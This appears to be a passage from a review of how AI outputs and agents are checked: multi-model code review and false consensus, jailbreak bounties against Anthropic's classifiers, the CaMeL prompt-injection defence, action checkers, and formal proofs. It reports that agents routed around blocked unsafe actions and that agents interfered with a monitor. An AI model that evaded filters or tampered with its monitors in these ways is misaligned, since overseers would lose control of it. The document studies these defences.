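Problems with the records weaken the whole study. Song excluded one set of Claude's self-reviews because most of the text of its findings also appeared in the program that had saved them, which left no proof that a model had written it. Other Claude records lack the original output. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked partly for shared Korean words, but Claude wrote many of its reviews of the Korean material in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of a second model.

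### False consensus

In Qiu and Gill's coding system, the reviewer and critic must agree on a review before the main model edits the code. A new round of review then begins. Qiu and Gill compared this system with simpler arrangements on the 105 programming problems and on 100 real code changes from GitHub. For the code changes, a language model compared the systems' comments with those of the original human reviewers and calculated an F1 score. Every arrangement used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role.

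| Arrangement | Programming problems solved | F1 on real code changes |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – |
| Self-review | 77% | – |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and a fourth who combines their reviews | 82% | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic who must cite evidence | – | 0.533 |

On the programming problems, the reviewer and critic did best, but they solved only about five more problems than the larger team. The main model could also revise its code over several rounds, while the systems with one or two reviewers allowed a single revision. Extra chances to revise may explain part of the improvement.

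On the real code changes, the same pair did worse than a single reviewer. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, in which the models agree without enough evidence. In one case the reviewer listed a real bug along with some vague worries, and the critic endorsed them all and added another. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as unfounded. In another case the critic found a bug that the reviewer had missed, but gave in when the reviewer disagreed confidently without citing any code. The final review didn't mention the bug, and anyone reading only that review would have thought that two reviewers had independently approved the code.

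The reviewer and critic had to produce a review they both accepted, which was easiest if they stopped arguing. Qiu and Gill changed only the instructions. The critic now had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or state a concern without such evidence. The reviewer could no longer dismiss a concern with a confident reply and had to cite code that confirmed or ruled out the suspected bug. The F1 score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of any arrangement.

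The new rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Qiu and Gill wrote it after studying failures on these 100 code changes, then measured the improvement on the same changes. They had no separate set to test whether the rule works on other code.

A third test used 500 real bug reports. With the reviewer and critic but without the new rule, the main model fixed 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% without review, and used about four and a half times as many tokens. In one failure, the reviewer raised a situation the bug report hadn't mentioned, and the critic didn't flag it as irrelevant. The main model added code to handle it and failed the tests, which a shorter fix without review had passed.

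Different models can also agree on wrong answers. *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a 2026 study of tutoring conversations, had three models classify 100 examples of how school pupils went wrong in mathematics. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the answers that human raters had settled on. The lower figures aren't terrible, since the human raters had a kappa of about 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences. But a developer who looked only at how well the models agreed would have thought them much more accurate than they were.

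### Refute-or-Promote

The clearest case of false consensus comes from a search for real software defects. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a 31-day campaign in which AI agents looked for flaws in security libraries and other widely used software. They proposed about 171 possible security defects, and each had to pass four stages:

1. One agent argues that the defect is real, and two others try to refute it. The opponents see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them.
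2. Two agents argue for the defect and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
3. An agent tries to demonstrate the defect by running code.
4. A model from another family reviews the claim, again with little background information.

Agarwal reviewed the final reports and sometimes overruled the agents. The process rejected about 79% of the candidates. Four of the remaining candidates received official vulnerability numbers, and software maintainers accepted fixes for several others.

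Agarwal made the third stage compulsory after a failure early in the campaign. More than 80 agents had worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all ten assigned to check one supposed flaw confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist. The ten had all made the same false assumption about how the code behaved, so more reviewers of the same kind would probably not have helped.

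Unanimous rejection can also be wrong. In lcms2, a colour management library, the agents dismissed a real defect because they thought only an impractically large file could trigger it. Agarwal overruled them, and an agent with different instructions then found a small file that triggered it. The defect later received one of the four vulnerability numbers.

It isn't possible to tell from the campaign which part of the process made it work, because Agarwal kept changing the rules in response to failures and never removed a single stage to measure its effect. Only 30 candidates, from two of the software projects, went through the final version of the process without having been used to develop it, and it rejected 25 of them. The results also depended on the choice of software. About 15 agents found two of the numbered vulnerabilities in one library, while more than 80 found none in the Chrome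 browser, which may have had fewer easy defects left. The model from another family rejected only about five candidates in the whole campaign, but it also found mistakes in three of 19 proposed fixes for one library.

The 79% rejection rate also doesn't measure the reviewers' quality, because discarding four in five candidates at random would give about the same rate. To judge the reviewers, Agarwal would have needed to know how many real defects they rejected, but nobody systematically checked the rejected candidates. The vulnerability numbers and accepted fixes are better evidence because they depended on the judgment of people outside the project. They show that the process as a whole, including an experienced human operator, could find real defects.

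### When the test is wrong

One demonstration in Agarwal's campaign appeared to confirm a leak of secret data, but the test had detected its own calculation rather than the library's, so it could not settle whether the library leaked.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study of AI code reviewers and found that the tests for one of that study's three collections of programs never ran. The test file defined the checks but didn't call them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 that were supposed to contain bugs.

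Farrag removed programs with doubtful labels and had six newer models review the rest. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. On closer examination, many of the rejected programs really were faulty, and correcting the labels lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. But Farrag looked mainly at programs that the models had rejected, and may have missed defects in programs that they accepted.

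When the program really had a bug, 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. But with the corrected labels, 28.9% of the changes to correct programs failed the tests or didn't run.

Farrag also gave the reviewers the results of running the examples in each program's written requirements. This reduced false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points, and the reduction was no longer clear once the labels were corrected. A filter that ran both the original program and the proposed fix was more effective. It overturned a rejection if the two programs gave the same results on every input, or if the fix failed where the original worked. The filter reversed 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, but some of those programs later turned out to be faulty, so not every reversal was an improvement.

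An outside check, such as a working test, has the strongest support of the conditions that might make built-in review reliable, because it can catch a mistake that every reviewer shares. Such checks are rare. *Autonomous Research Agents* found nine research systems that ran a full cycle of experiments on their own, but only one had its results validated from outside during the cycle, and that system predates language models.

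Competence matters too, since the weak reviewers in Tanveer's and Song's experiments brought no clear benefit. The case for independence is less certain, because in both experiments the reviewer from another model family may also have been more capable, and copies of a single model did well in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The rule that critics must cite evidence has the least support, with only one comparison behind it. But it is easy to adopt, and when no test is available, a person can at least check the citation.

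## Filters, rule checks and proofs, and what outside testers found

A model can ignore an AI reviewer's advice, as the solvers in Yang and colleagues' experiment often did. Developers also build checks that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as filters that block its replies, rules that block its actions and proofs about the code it writes. Outsiders have attacked or examined some of these checks, so we can compare what each approach found in the same system.

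### Anthropic's filters

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic turns a list of written rules, the "constitution", into training data for the filters (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). Some rules describe content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and others describe content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

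1. A model without safety training writes requests that cover all the rules, along with harmless and harmful replies.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers add ordinary requests from contractors and train two classifiers, one for users' inputs and one for the model's outputs.

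The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token $x_t$, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply as soon as

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)>\tau$$

A lower threshold $\tau$ stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic generated 10,000 attacks to test the filters, which cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The test attacks were not in the training data, but Anthropic had generated both, so the 4.4% is a poor guide to how well the filters would stop attacks devised by outsiders. It also doesn't measure whether any one attack would work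 on many different requests.

### The private bounty and the public trial

Before that test, Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack an early version of the filters, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people actively took part over two months, and estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours, though the total could be between 3,200 and 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

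In one report that had looked like a success, the classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but a fault in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed the fault.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a more practical version for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another participant's jailbreak a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

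The early version may have been stronger, but these results don't prove it. If attackers find one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in 4,700 hours is

$$e^{-4700/3700}\approx 28\%$$

The public trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic judge when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but on a real service it could have repaired them or investigated people who kept setting them off.

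The judge, a Claude model, had problems too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the judge would have changed 0.26% of all results. Most of the affected participants had submitted their answers again.

### The later version

Anthropic held another invitation-only bounty in May 2025 for the filters on Claude Opus 4 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness that further testing found in the original design. The output classifier checked replies without the user's request, but some replies can be understood only alongside the request. They therefore tried a single "exchange classifier" that processes both together.

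The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. It doesn't block conversations itself, so its false alarms do little harm.

The table shows how each system did against red teamers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

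| System | Queries by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The vulnerability rate halved, but the counts are small. The first two rows had 15 vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier received about a quarter as many queries. If it were no better than the old pair, it would have about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in four. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty for the two-stage system used different questions and rewards.

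No attack in the bounty for the two-stage system got it to answer every question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The final version makes the first check cheaper still. It uses a linear probe, which takes numbers the model has already calculated while writing its reply, $\psi_t$, and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability:

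$$P(\text{harmful})=\sigma(w^\top\psi_t+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. Running the whole system takes less than a fortieth of the compute needed for the exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, where it could flag exchanges but not block them, it flagged 0.05%.

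Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on this version without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 570 hours. FAR.AI also failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, which is further evidence that Anthropic's layered safeguards work, but FAR.AI used fixed combinations of known methods.

### Rules for an agent's actions

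A filter has to recognise an attack in order to stop it. Another approach is to assume that an attacker will deceive the model and limit what the model can do afterwards. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the actions to take. It never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted material.
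2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts from it, such as an address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record, for every piece of data, of where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy written in code. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user for permission.

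For example, a user might ask the agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add an action, because the planning model never reads the notes. An attacker who can edit them could still replace Bob's address with another. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, and the policy can forbid sending the document to anyone who doesn't already have access to it.

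If the interpreter and policy are correct, untrusted text can't change the planned program or send data where the policy forbids, whatever the text says. This guarantee therefore holds against adaptive attacks as well as static ones.

An agent can do less with CaMeL. It completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. The agent has trouble when the right action depends on data the planning model isn't given, as when a user asks it to follow whatever instructions are in an email. The planning model may also fail because it lacks information about the form a tool's results will take.

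The guarantee does not cover some attacks. A dishonest hotel review can still mislead the second model, so the user gets a bad recommendation even though the agent has done nothing forbidden. Someone watching the agent might infer private information from which actions it takes or how long they take. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if the user pastes in an attacker's instructions. And a user who gets too many requests for permission may start approving them all.

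The AgentDojo results are not really outside testing, since CaMeL's designers ran the test and Debenedetti had also led the work on the benchmark. But the results measured how much useful work the agent can still do, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, recommend judging such checks by the safe success rate:

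$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without breaking a rule}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

In one study, a checker blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions, but the agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings. When the checker blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts during a task, and the checker has an independent 94% chance of blocking each, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. Even if the checker blocks all ten, the agent may not finish the task.

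That checker judged actions one at a time, so the result doesn't apply directly to CaMeL, which plans the whole task in advance. The result also comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty.

Someone also has to write the policy that a checker enforces, and the checker will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. An agent may also interfere with a monitor placed inside the system it works in. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its own agents had done this.

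### Proofs about software

A computer-checked proof can establish how a program will behave before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, using the kind of proof that used to take experts years.

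The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic and Theorem started from 239 existing fuzz tests. For each test program $P$, Claude had to prove that

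$$\forall x:\quad |x|<64\text{ MB}\;\Rightarrow\;P(x)\text{ exits normally}$$

In words, no input $x$ smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code by a programmer). A fuzzer that tries $n$ inputs establishes this only for those $n$. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

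A proof can cover them all because it follows the program's logic instead of trying one input at a time. Suppose that a program copies an input of $n$ bytes into a space with room for 100, and stops when it reaches the end of the input or has copied 100 bytes. If $i$ is the number of bytes copied so far, then

$$0\le i\le \min(n,100)$$

This is true at the start, when $i=0$. The program copies another byte only if $i$ is less than both $n$ and 100, so there is room for the byte, and the condition is still true afterwards. It therefore stays true at every step, whatever the input contains. If the programmer had written 101 instead of 100, this argument would fail. A tester would trigger the bug only with an input longer than 100 bytes, and even then the program might not visibly crash.

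Claude wrote its proofs for Rocq, a system in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Nobody could read that much, but nobody needs to because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker will reject any nonsense an AI writes and make it try again. An AI reviewer might share the author's false assumptions, but the kernel applies fixed rules of logic.

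While trying to write proofs for this project, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library. If Claude repaired a program before proving it, the proof covers only the repaired version. Claude couldn't complete proofs for some programs.

The proofs are also limited to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most phones and laptops use other processors and run different compiled code. They hold only if the program does one thing at a time, Linux behaves like the simplified model of it used in the proofs, and the hardware works properly.

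A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer, as when a password checker accepts every password. Such faults are logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

### Checking the specification

A proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the statement somebody wanted to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of programs that turn ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The test included the deliberately false statement that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$ (the correct value is 45). One program added the assumption that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies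 $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement could then be proved.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company and have a commercial interest in careful specifications, but the studies they cite support their argument. In one, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. The checker accepted 89.5% as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In another, AI models described real software in a formal language. Their descriptions were nearly always grammatical, but scored only about 46% for matching what the software did.

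Specifications written by people and those in established benchmarks are sometimes wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

Outsiders have also found faults in software that its developers described as verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in a cryptography library from Cryspen, a company with which it was in a public dispute. It said the library's specification had described a different calculation from the official standard since August 2024. It also said the developers had set their tools to assume, without proof, that the code matched the specification, so the tools did not detect that the two differed.

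Sometimes the fault is in software that a proof relies on but does not cover. Ten AI agents wrote a data compression program and proved it correct in Lean, another proof system. kirancodes reports in *Who watches the watchers* that fuzzing then found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs to run. The proof covered the compression program, not the runtime, so it could not have revealed the error. Gunton reports that reviewers also found gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine with Lean proofs for its core components.

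Keles argues that a bug report is easier to trust than a proof because anybody can run the input that is said to cause a failure. A proof is meant to show that no input causes one, and a mistake in the specification or the model of the computer can make it worthless. Keles would therefore like people to state which properties they have proved and what they had to assume, instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic and Theorem removed one such assumption, that the compiler works correctly, by proving facts about the compiled code.

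Testing can help check the remaining assumptions. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. To check the description itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so differed because of known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it compared the interpreter only with the description and not with Python itself.
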